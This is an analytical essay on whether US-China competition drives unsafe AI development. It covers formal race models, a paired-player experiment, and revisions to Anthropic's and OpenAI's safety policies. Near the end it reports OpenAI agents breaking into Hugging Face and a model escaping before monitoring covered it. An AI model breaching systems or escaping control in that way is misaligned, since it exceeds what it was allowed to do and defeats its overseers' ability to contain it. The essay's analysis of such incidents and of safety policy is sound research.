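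China could have a secret project that its public plans don't mention. But a serious state effort to build AGI would need to gather scarce compute in one place, and Transformer finds no concerted move to do so. The AI Futures Project hasn't seen the merger of Chinese projects that AI 2027 predicted either. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with "a rotating cast of dozens" in China. Spreading scarce compute across so many companies is a poor way to reach AGI first, though competition could still make each of them hurry.

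Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has questioned whether Chinese AI is advanced enough to run into the risks American companies are debating. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, Thorbecke quotes him as suggesting that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they can feel the risks too, though he acknowledged the need for balance. Xu's doubt supports the view that China is behind, but speeding up as he suggests would bring it closer to a race.

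Chinese companies are more openly interested in AGI than their government is. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build it. Their companies have much less money to do so than their American rivals, since China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. They may also mean something different by AGI. Several prominent Chinese scientists, including the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao, believe that real AGI must be able to act in the physical world, in which case larger language models alone would not be enough.

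Thorbecke reports that Chinese companies are putting far more resources into agents, AI systems that act with little supervision. She also cites Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI and argues that many people in the West underestimate China's progress on self-improving AI, partly because Chinese researchers use different words for it. If Qian is right, this would be the most important evidence for a close race, because a six-month lag could disappear or grow enormously during a takeoff. Thorbecke's column doesn't give enough detail to judge Qian's argument.

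In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian argues that Americans often mistake Chinese ambitions for achievements and resources for useful capabilities. Her caution applies to spending on agents, which is a resource, and to a chief executive's wish to build AGI, which is an ambition.

The two countries could also be competing hard for something other than AGI. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre distinguish the contest for AGI from contests over military use, economic use and the supply of AI infrastructure to the rest of the world. In 2025 they thought the United States was narrowly ahead on AGI but in a much weaker position in the other contests. China installs more industrial robots than any other country. Winning these other contests doesn't require anyone to build superintelligence in a hurry, although rushed military use of AI could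 still help start a war.

### What China does about safety

Chinese officials have begun to publicly discuss losing control of AI. In September 2026 China released its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, along with an English version. According to Thorbecke, the framework warns that AI has shown a "self-accelerating trend" and calls for vigilance over whether this could escape human control. Chan and colleagues raised a similar concern about automated research. President Xi Jinping has also said that AI must stay under human control.

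Chinese companies publish little about how they act on such concerns. According to Anthropic, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results as of 2025, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests and resisted attempts to hijack it better than other Chinese open-weight models. But it never refused requests to build working exploits, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did.

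These weaknesses matter for misuse whatever caused them, but they are poor evidence for step 3. A small company with little money might neglect safety even if it were not chasing an American rival.

### How the race story reached Washington

Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to 2017, when China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later decided the claim was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones.

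Companies then used the argument for many purposes. Palantir and Scale AI warned about China while seeking and winning Pentagon contracts. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website opposing SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, which the site argued would help China take the lead. When the Trump administration asked for comments on its AI plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and referred to it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules for training data.

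People worried about AI safety also spread the story. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the Biden administration came to fear that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to build it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all others. Transformer traces these ideas partly to Amodei and to think tanks funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The foundation, since renamed, is Transformer's main funder, as the article discloses.

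The claim that China is close behind the United States and racing it to AGI could be true even if it serves the people who make it. Transformer accepts that some of them sincerely believe it, and their interests differ. Anthropic cites competition with China as a reason to tighten chip controls, while Nvidia cites it as a reason to relax them. At most one of them is right about the policy, but both could be right that China is close behind. The test results support that, but they don't support the claim that Beijing is sprinting towards AGI, for which the evidence is much weaker.

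The claim that China is racing could become true because Americans act on it. The Cairo Review warned in 2025 that efforts to hold China back were creating the arms race they were supposed to win. Transformer describes a meeting in Shanghai that year, just after the Trump administration published an AI plan that opens by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant complained that this declaration made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety rules.

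A longer lead would not necessarily persuade Washington to slow down. Several people there told Qian that the United States could slow down more comfortably if it were further ahead of China, but nobody had a clear answer when she asked how far ahead would be enough.

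## Race models and an experiment on safety effort

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a simplified race in which teams can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. It calculates how large a lead the front-runner needs to take full precautions and still finish first. This model and most of its successors assume a trade-off between speed and safety, then calculate how far competition pushes the racers towards speed. They therefore can't prove step 3's claim that real companies neglect safety because of a race. They are more useful for working out when a race would have that effect and what would weaken it.

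### How much safety a lead buys

Each team in the model has a capability, *c*, and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the first powerful AI, so a weaker team can win by taking fewer precautions. Only the winner's precautions affect the outcome. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

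A team's payoff is 1 if it succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival succeeds, the team's payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* (enmity) is how much the team minds the rival's safe win. A team with *e* = 0 doesn't care who builds the AI, while for a team with *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know one another's capabilities, and call the gap between the best two the lead. The follower can win only by choosing a safety level below the leader's *s* minus the lead. If it goes just below that level, it wins and gets about *s* − lead. If it stays behind, the leader wins and the follower gets *s*(1 − *e*). Undercutting therefore pays only when

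*s* − lead > *s*(1 − *e*), or *s* > lead / *e*.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the follower a reason to undercut it, so it chooses

*s* = min(1, lead / *e*).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, and its AI has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. With an enmity of 0.4, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5. The follower could then win with a safety level just under 0.3, which would be worth about 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.3 to it, so the follower gains nothing by winning.

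The leader can take full precautions without losing the race once its lead is at least as large as *e*, the follower's enmity. A leader that had no ill will toward its rivals would therefore still have to cut its precautions if they dreaded its victory. Convincing them that they would be all right if the leader won has the same effect as lengthening the lead. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust between nations, sharing discoveries and merging projects.

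### More teams and better information

Armstrong and colleagues also consider a version of the race in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. They thought this was close to the situation in AI research in 2013, when organisations knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is high, capability mostly decides the race and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

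With *n* equally ignorant teams, each wins with probability 1/*n*. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning in proportion to 1/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance at *s* = μ/(*en*), again capped at 1. Below that cap, doubling the number of teams halves the level of safety.

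The table applies their formulas to an example with μ = 2 and *e* = 1.

| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. When capabilities are public, extra teams make it more likely that the top two are close in capability. An exception arises when teams know only their own capability, because then only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. In this case, with μ = 4 and *e* = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

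More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about capabilities, because nobody knows that a rival is right behind. A leader that learns this has to give up most of its precautions to stay in front. But the teams in this model choose their safety level only once, so they can't respond to what a rival does. The model is therefore a poor argument for keeping AI progress secret, and a more recent model in which racers can respond to each other gives the opposite result.

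### When regulation helps or harms

In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and three colleagues use evolutionary game theory to study a population of developers. The developers race in pairs, and those who do badly tend to copy those who do well. Unsafe developers work faster but risk a setback that wipes out their gains.

The simplest case is a short race for a prize that outweighs every other payoff. Suppose unsafe development is *k* times as fast as safe development and leads to a setback with probability *p*. Two developers who make the same choice share the prize, but two unsafe ones finish *k* times sooner, so they earn more per unit of time than two safe ones if *k*(1 − *p*) is above 1. Each developer has a stronger reason to be unsafe, because an unsafe developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize. If half of all opponents are safe, a safe developer wins a quarter of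 the prize on average, while an unsafe one wins three-quarters of it, multiplied by *k*(1 − *p*). Unsafe development therefore has the advantage if 3*k*(1 − *p*) is above 1.

If unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, these conditions give two thresholds for the risk of a setback, 33% and 78%. Between 33% and 78%, unsafe development spreads even though the developers would all earn more if everyone were safe, so a rule that enforces safety helps them. Below 33%, the same rule makes them worse off by slowing down a technology that is worth the risk. Above 78%, safe developers do better even without a rule. In long races, where everyday earnings matter more than the prize, Han and his colleagues also find conditions in which developers lose out by being too cautious and policy should encourage them to take risks.

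This analysis counts only what developers gain and lose. If a setback also harmed other people, regulation would be worthwhile at a much lower risk than 33%. Hardly anyone would accept a one in three chance of human extinction to get a technology a third sooner, so for the catastrophes in the warning, safety rules would do harm in this way in very few cases.

### When two rivals hold back

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that observe each other and can change how fast they develop AI at any time. Each firm's speed ranges from 0, a complete pause, to 1, the fastest possible. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed, *g*, whatever the firms do. Once the more capable firm's AI advances beyond safety knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Because the firms choose only their speed, safety can fall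 behind capability without either firm cutting its safety budget.

A firm's profits grow with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrink as its rival's capability grows, at a lower rate β. Each firm can race at full speed, which is set to 1, or "pace", which means advancing only as fast as safety does, at speed *g*. Profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β) when both firms race than when both pace. If the hazard, which is the risk of disaster per unit of time, is higher than this, both firms prefer that both pace. But a firm whose rival will race regardless gives up more profit growth by pacing, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival doesn't slow down too. It therefore keeps racing until the hazard exceeds that higher figure.

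At low hazards, the firms can't keep up a permanent agreement to pace. At high hazards, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium, because a firm would gain by changing its behaviour alone. In between, racing and pacing are both equilibria. One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples has α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, which puts the cutoffs at 0.5 and 1. Its hazard is equivalent to 0.9, which falls between them. Two firms that start level, with no gap between capability and safety, each get a value of 0.40 if both pace and 0.345 if both race. A firm with a small lead that slows down for a while against a rival that races regardless gets 0.340. Both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

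In this middle range, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A firm or government that wrongly believes its rival will never slow down has a good reason to race, and by racing it gives the rival the same reason.

The leader's choice also depends on how far safety already lags behind capability. The leader pauses to let safety catch up if the gap is small. With a large gap, it would lose so much growth by waiting, and be exposed to disaster for so long, that it prefers to keep racing. Firms that delay an agreement too long may therefore no longer have a reason to keep it, even though the danger is greater.

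Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a firm that develops a model undetected can build a lasting lead before its rival responds. In the middle range of hazards, firms can sustain pacing only if the delay before detection is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay. Information therefore has the opposite effect from the one Armstrong and colleagues found. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it deters a firm from breaking away because its rival can detect the move and punish it. In the single-choice race, a leader can use information only to judge how far it can cut safety. Real developers make many decisions over several years, so Fudenberg and Koh's result seems the better guide, but a company that expects to reach a decisive capability within weeks is closer to the single-choice race.

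The modeled firms care only about profits, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also cared about the harm to everyone else. On the other hand, both firms know the true hazard. Hubinger and LeCun would estimate it very differently, and a company that mistakenly believed the hazard was low would race even if everyone in the industry, including its own shareholders, stood to gain from pacing.

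### How much of the hurry comes from competition

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) again models firms that choose their level of safety, here by dividing limited resources between safety and speed. Speed improves a firm's chance of reaching AGI first. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more into speed and less into safety, so AGI is more likely to end in disaster when it arrives. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. Mergers, limits on resources, binding commitments or a cautious public developer can help, but only under some conditions.

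*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to measure what makes competing companies hurry. In its scenario, three companies go through a takeoff that starts with an automated coder and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its compute to use for making AI more capable, while the share for safety research stays at 5%. Slower progress gives safety research more time, which makes each later stage less dangerous.

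A company that finishes a month earlier gains 0.25% from discounting, because it gets its profits sooner, and 2.5% from a better chance of winning the market, for a total of 2.75%. But each of the three companies counts only a third of the danger its research creates, since a catastrophe destroys all three. A company will therefore accept a month's delay only if the delay reduces the total hazard by at least three times 2.75%, or about 8.3 percentage points.

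Gan attributes 0.25 points of this hurdle to discounting, 0.5 to the shared hazard and 7.5 to the contest between the companies. The table shows what happens without some of these pressures. The takeoff length in the second row comes from putting Gan's other figures into his formula for arrival dates.

| Pressures on each company | Hurdle for a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
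|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting, shared hazard and contest | 8.3 points | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Discounting and contest | 2.75 points | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Discounting and shared hazard | 0.75 points | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Discounting only, under a common rule | 0.25 points | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the improvement a common rule achieves. If the companies already count all the danger their own research creates, removing the contest lowers the chance from 33% to 6%, which is 39% of that same improvement. The contest and the companies' failure to count all that danger multiply each other's effects, so neither percentage is the contest's true share. Gan averages the two percentages to get 65%.

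The figure of 7.5 comes from a calculation, not from measuring how companies behave. Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their compute on capability research, works out how much danger a month's delay would remove at that speed, and attributes to the contest whatever discounting and shared hazard can't explain. The 75% chance of catastrophe and the 18 months come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project.

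The result also depends heavily on how dangerous a full-speed takeoff is. If the chance of catastrophe is 25%, the hurdle is only 1.7 points and the contest's average share of the improvement falls to 44%. Below about 12%, the contest explains none of the hurry, because discounting and shared hazard alone would make companies spend more than half their compute on research. The contest is therefore needed to explain why companies don't slow down only if one thinks that the danger is very high and that the companies understand this.

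Competition still has a large effect on the outcome in Gan's main example. Two companies would spend 11% of their compute on capability research and face a 53% chance of catastrophe, while four or five would spend 95% and face an 81% chance. If one of three companies slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their research only from 50% to 35% of compute, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of the drop when the rule binds all three.

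Rules that cover only safety effort reduce the risk of catastrophe much less than rules that also cover speed. If all three companies must spend 25% of their compute on safety instead of 5%, they raise capability research to 75%, which is all the compute they have left. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%. Gan applies this result to the White House Accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not each company's speed.

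The common rule is less realistic. It cuts capability research to almost nothing because the companies in the model earn nothing from better products along the way, and the public gets no benefit from earlier AI. If the rule may delay the end of takeoff by at most 12 months, the companies use 7.7% of their compute for research and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 47%, which is still a large reduction but much smaller than the one in the table.

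### An experiment with paired players

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited 471 people online to play a game and analysed the choices of 338. Each participant played a company racing against one other participant and repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. A Safe choice moved a player one step forward, and an Unsafe choice one and a half. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points per round, whatever the rival did. The race lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each round. The player who went furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

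Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, in which they lost all their earnings from the race. The risk was proportional to the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. A winner in the 90% group who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds therefore had a 45% chance of a setback.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length under the rules, two players who always chose Safe would earn 59 points each. Two who always chose Unsafe would earn 68 each without a setback, but the risk of one lowers the average to about 61 points in the 10% group, 27 in the 60% group and 7 in the 90% group. Both players would do much better by staying Safe in the two riskier groups. But a player could beat an always-Safe opponent by choosing Unsafe just once. Even in the 90% group, this carried only a 10% risk of a setback and was worth about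 99 points on average.

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, but the average share of Unsafe choices was 56% in both groups. One possible reason is that the maximum applied only to players who always chose Unsafe, so it mattered much less to someone who used a few Unsafe choices to get ahead. The players' willingness to take risks, measured by a choice between gambles before the race, didn't predict their behaviour either.

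Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10% group after seeing these results, and its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time. The lower risk may explain that rate, but so may other differences between the groups. About 69% of players in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group. After adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the researchers no longer found a statistically significant difference in how often the groups chose Unsafe.

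The paper's main conclusions come from exploratory analysis, which looks for patterns after the data are collected and is more likely to find accidental ones. The clearest pattern is that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had, with odds 2.4 times as high in one analysis. In another, which accounted for some pairs being generally more reckless than others, the link was weaker and just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

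The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker still. In the simplest analysis that includes race position, players who were ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. In a more complicated analysis, being behind increased Unsafe choices if both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, but the result was only just significant. If a player had chosen Unsafe and the opponent Safe, being behind was associated with fewer Unsafe choices. Falling behind may well make people reckless, but a new experiment would have to test this as a prediction.

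The experiment can't show whether competition makes people less safe. Every player had one rival and the same prize to win, and the researchers varied only the risk. No players developed the technology alone, and none were in a group where everyone received the same reward whoever finished first. Some players may have chosen Unsafe simply because it paid more in every round. To measure the effect of competition, an experiment would have to vary the number of rivals or the size of the prize while keeping everything else the same.

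The experiment also differed from the warning in who would be harmed. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while a catastrophe would harm both sides and people who weren't racing. Players might be more careful if their choices could ruin everyone, or less careful if they expected the other player to ruin everyone anyway.

### Two countries with several companies each

None of these models matches the actual contest, in which several companies compete within each country and each government can set rules for its own companies. Armstrong and colleagues assume that all teams have the same enmity towards each other, but their reasoning still works if enmities differ. The leader then faces a separate limit of lead / *e* for each rival, and the lowest limit determines how safe the leader can be.

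Suppose a lead of 0.1 in the model represents two months, the most that Lifland and Kokotajlo said separated the top American companies, and a lead of 0.35 represents China's lag of about seven months. Suppose also that the Chinese follower has an enmity of 1, which would limit the leader's safety to 0.35. If the American follower's enmity is 0.4, its limit is lower, at 0.25, so China makes no difference. China would reduce the leader's safety only if the Chinese follower's enmity were more than 3.5 times the American follower's. With an American enmity of 0.2, for example, safety would be 0.5 without China and 0.35 with it.

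On these figures, most of the shortfall in safety comes from competition between American companies, which Washington could limit without Beijing's agreement. If the companies merged or followed a common rule, the leader's safety would rise from 0.25 to 0.35 in the first example, but competition from the Chinese follower would keep it from rising further. If a stolen model or faster Chinese progress cut China's lag to two months, that upper limit would fall from 0.35 to 0.1.

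Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. The two governments fit the model in one respect, since each can watch the other for years and respond. But a government can hide a programme for longer than a company that has to sell its models, which makes pacing harder. Governments also have more to lose in a disaster than their companies' profits, which makes pacing easier. If rivalry intensifies, so that each side suffers more from the other's progress, β rises and both are worse off when both race. With a constant hazard, they can then sustain pacing at a lower level of danger, but the point at which racing stops being an equilibrium doesn't change. Greater hostility therefore gives the two governments more to gain from an agreement, but it doesn't make racing less likely if they fail to reach one.

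Gan models three companies with no foreign rival, and he leaves restraint between countries to a separate paper. We can still use his formula for the contest to estimate roughly what would happen if a rule bound only American companies. Each month of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A Chinese company that finished seven months after three American companies that were tied would have about a 16% chance of winning the market. If the American companies followed the common rule and took 69 months instead of 18, a Chinese company that kept its old pace would finish 44 months before them and have about a 90% chance.

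That calculation probably exaggerates China's advantage, because Chinese companies would have less American work to copy. ChinaTalk estimates that without such help, China would lag by up to 14 months. Even with a 14-month lag, the Chinese company would finish after 32 months, more than three years ahead of American companies that followed the rule. An American rule that delayed the end of takeoff by less than seven months would keep American companies in front even if China didn't slow down.

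## Safety commitments that companies changed under competition

Race models only describe how competition could make developers less careful, but the companies' safety policies offer some evidence of whether it has. Each policy sets out which dangerous abilities a company tests its models for and what the company will do if it finds them. The companies publish new versions, so anyone can see which promises have changed. Anthropic and OpenAI have both written policies that let them do less if their rivals are careless.

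### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set the safeguards required at each level of model capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still described it as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe it as a commitment to pause, and it applied regardless of what other companies did.

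Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on February 24, 2026, makes the promise to delay depend on competitors. The table summarises the policy's commitments, and its final row covers a case they leave out.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
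| Every close competitor has strong safety measures | To match or exceed them, and to delay until it does |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

The warning describes the situation in the last row. Anthropic would still have other duties, such as publishing risk reports, but it would not have promised to stop.

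The promises to delay cover only "highly capable" models, which version 3.0 defines as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace, which suggests that the company may be close to this point. The comparison is loose because METR used a more recent baseline and Anthropic revised its definition in July.

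Even past that point, Anthropic may not have to delay. It counts as being in the lead only if it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, and Lifland and Kokotajlo estimate that the top American companies are two months or less apart. It is bound by its competitors' good behaviour only if it has strong evidence that all of them can show their models are safe. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Uncertainty about rivals wouldn't have mattered under the old policy, but now it leaves the company free to continue.

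Anthropic attributes the change to what it calls a collective action problem. If it stopped while others carried on, it says, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy. Anthropic says it had not yet had to choose between pausing and falling behind, but changed its promise because that situation looked likely enough to prepare for.

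The argument is reasonable if one company's pause would barely reduce the total risk. But a company can use it at any level of risk, because it can always say that others would build the same thing. If Anthropic relies on this argument to proceed when the industry's overall risk is high, its own rules require it to describe how its safeguards compare with its competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must both approve. These rules make the decision more visible, but they don't set a level of risk at which Anthropic has to stop.

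Version 3.0 is unusually explicit about the gap between what Anthropic thinks the world needs and what it will promise alone. For example, Anthropic recommends that every developer of AI that could help expert teams make new biological or chemical weapons worse than past pandemics have safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to defeat. Anthropic itself promises to advise policymakers and to maintain protections at least as strong as those it already uses for less dangerous models, extended to more kinds of misuse.

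Some critics objected that Anthropic had made an unconditional pledge conditional. Its defenders could answer that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. But the pledge was still a promise, and people may have worked for Anthropic or trusted it partly because of that promise.

In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4, published in July, goes slightly further by saying the company "would strongly consider" doing so. In November Anthropic used that freedom and postponed training its next model. This shows that a weaker promise doesn't always lead to weaker behaviour, but outsiders can no longer point to a rule if Anthropic decides differently next time.

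### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI had added a similar condition to its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The framework sorts dangerous abilities into two levels. Models that reach High need adequate safeguards before release, and models that reach Critical also need them during development. But if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its requirements for that kind of ability.

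It can do so only if it judges that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and share information to support that claim. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out the clause at the time.

If every company had such a clause and kept to it, none could be the first to lower its standards. But a developer without one could, and OpenAI might then lower its own standards to just above that developer's. Another company with a similar clause could treat OpenAI's change as a reason to relax too. The requirement not to add meaningfully to the overall risk is meant to prevent this, but each company would judge its own contribution, and several small contributions could add up to a large one.

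Rivals can affect OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't use this clause. When its safety advisers decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough, they take into account the risk that other companies' models already pose.

Google DeepMind and Meta used related reasoning in the frameworks they published in February 2025. Google DeepMind argued that one company's security measures lose much of their value to society if others don't adopt them. Meta based its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophic attack, so a Meta model could, in principle, fall below the threshold if a rival released an equally capable one.

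In August 2026, OpenAI made its safeguards stricter because its agents had broken into Hugging Face and its Astra model might have reached the Critical level for hacking. It did not invoke its clause when it made this change. The 2025 framework had said OpenAI expected to update the document before any model reached that level, but OpenAI was only starting to rewrite it in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The policy had fallen behind the technology, which can happen even to a company with no competitors if its models improve quickly enough.

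### Compute, staff and testing time

A company can follow its safety policy fully and still give safety work too few people or too little compute. The best-known broken promise about such resources is OpenAI's. In July 2023, it said that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the compute it had secured so far to aligning superintelligence. It disbanded the team responsible in May 2024, after both of the team's leaders resigned. One of them, Jan Leike, wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products".

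The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time staff and outside testers had to check new models from months to days. The newspaper's sources blamed pressure to release quickly and stay ahead of rivals. OpenAI said it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Both explanations could be true, and the shorter testing time alone doesn't show how many problems the tests missed.

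However, OpenAI has more recently added compute for safety monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a new system that monitors the company's stronger models during training and tests that involve tools. For Astra, it monitors all use with tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring requires additional compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, which is the compute used to run those models. This figure is unrelated to the 2023 promise, and it is a much smaller commitment than a fifth of all OpenAI's compute.

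The monitoring had not covered the model that escaped in July. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. If he is right, the failure came from a mistaken forecast. Haste could have contributed to the mistake, but nothing OpenAI has published shows that it did.

Experts consulted by Fortune (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on compute to investigate the incident. OpenAI's revenue was running at $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, so even the higher figure is less than seven hours' revenue. The delays to its research probably cost far more.

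Anthropic says dozens of engineers who had worked on making models more capable now work on safety, security and monitoring, and more than 100 others are following them, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The company also says it has fixed over 18,000 internal security vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October the company finished an automated system for finding ways around its biological weapons safeguards, nearly three months early. Anthropic set this goal and judged for itself that it had met it.

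These figures don't show whether safety's share of resources has grown. Anthropic gives the number of people moved without saying how many worked on safety before or how many were hired for other work in the meantime. OpenAI gives the share of one kind of compute that one safeguard uses. Neither figure is enough to check the assumption in Gan's race model that companies use 5% of their compute for safety research. Checking it would require each company to publish its safety spending and total spending every year, using the same definition of safety spending.

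### Whether competition caused the changes

Companies have given several reasons for loosening their safety policies, most of which didn't involve rivals. One change in the table made a policy stricter.

| Date | Change | Company's stated reason | Cites rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic runs its full tests every six months instead of three | Frequent testing left too little time for thorough testing | No |
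| March 2025 | Anthropic stops promising to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels | No |
| April 2025 | OpenAI stops tracking persuasion as a severe risk | It doesn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm | No |
| April 2025 | OpenAI may lower safeguards after a rival's release | A careless release limits what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve | Yes |
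| May 2025 | Anthropic's security standard stops covering sophisticated insiders | Current models don't warrant it | No |
| February 2026 | Anthropic makes its promises to delay depend on competitors | One company's pause might make the world less safe | Yes |
| August 2026 | OpenAI requires monitoring for more training and testing | The Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities | No |

A company's stated reason for changing a safety commitment may not be the real one. A company that wants to save money has a motive to call a test unnecessary, and blaming reckless rivals sounds better than admitting that a promise had become expensive to keep. Still, the details of what changed can help distinguish between these explanations.

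Better knowledge of the risks explains part of Anthropic's rewrite. Two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic (2026) wrote that confidently ruling out one of its thresholds for automated AI research was "becoming increasingly difficult" and depended on subjective judgements. A company facing that difficulty could sensibly replace fixed thresholds and lists of safeguards with written arguments about risk. But difficulty in measuring a model's abilities doesn't justify making a delay depend on having a "significant lead", a condition that makes sense only as a response to competition. The timing is also consistent with Anthropic weakening its commitments because they were about to become burdensome.

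Pressure from investors is harder to separate from pressure from competitors, because investors lose money when a rival overtakes the company they own. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, nine months after the rewrite, so public shareholders can't have caused the rewrite, though private investors might have. Eleven days after the listing, Anthropic announced that it was postponing its next model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei as calling the setbacks to its launches "costly delays". Investors evidently didn't prevent this delay, but a newly listed company that had just raised $81.3 billion could afford it more easily than most.

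The political climate also affects safety commitments through competition. Version 3.0 says the best solution would be for third parties to decide which frontier developers must prove their systems safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. Anthropic's main reason for dropping its old pledge would disappear if such a system covered all its serious competitors. OpenAI makes a similar complaint in a November 2026 essay. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and says its September pause hurt its competitive position.

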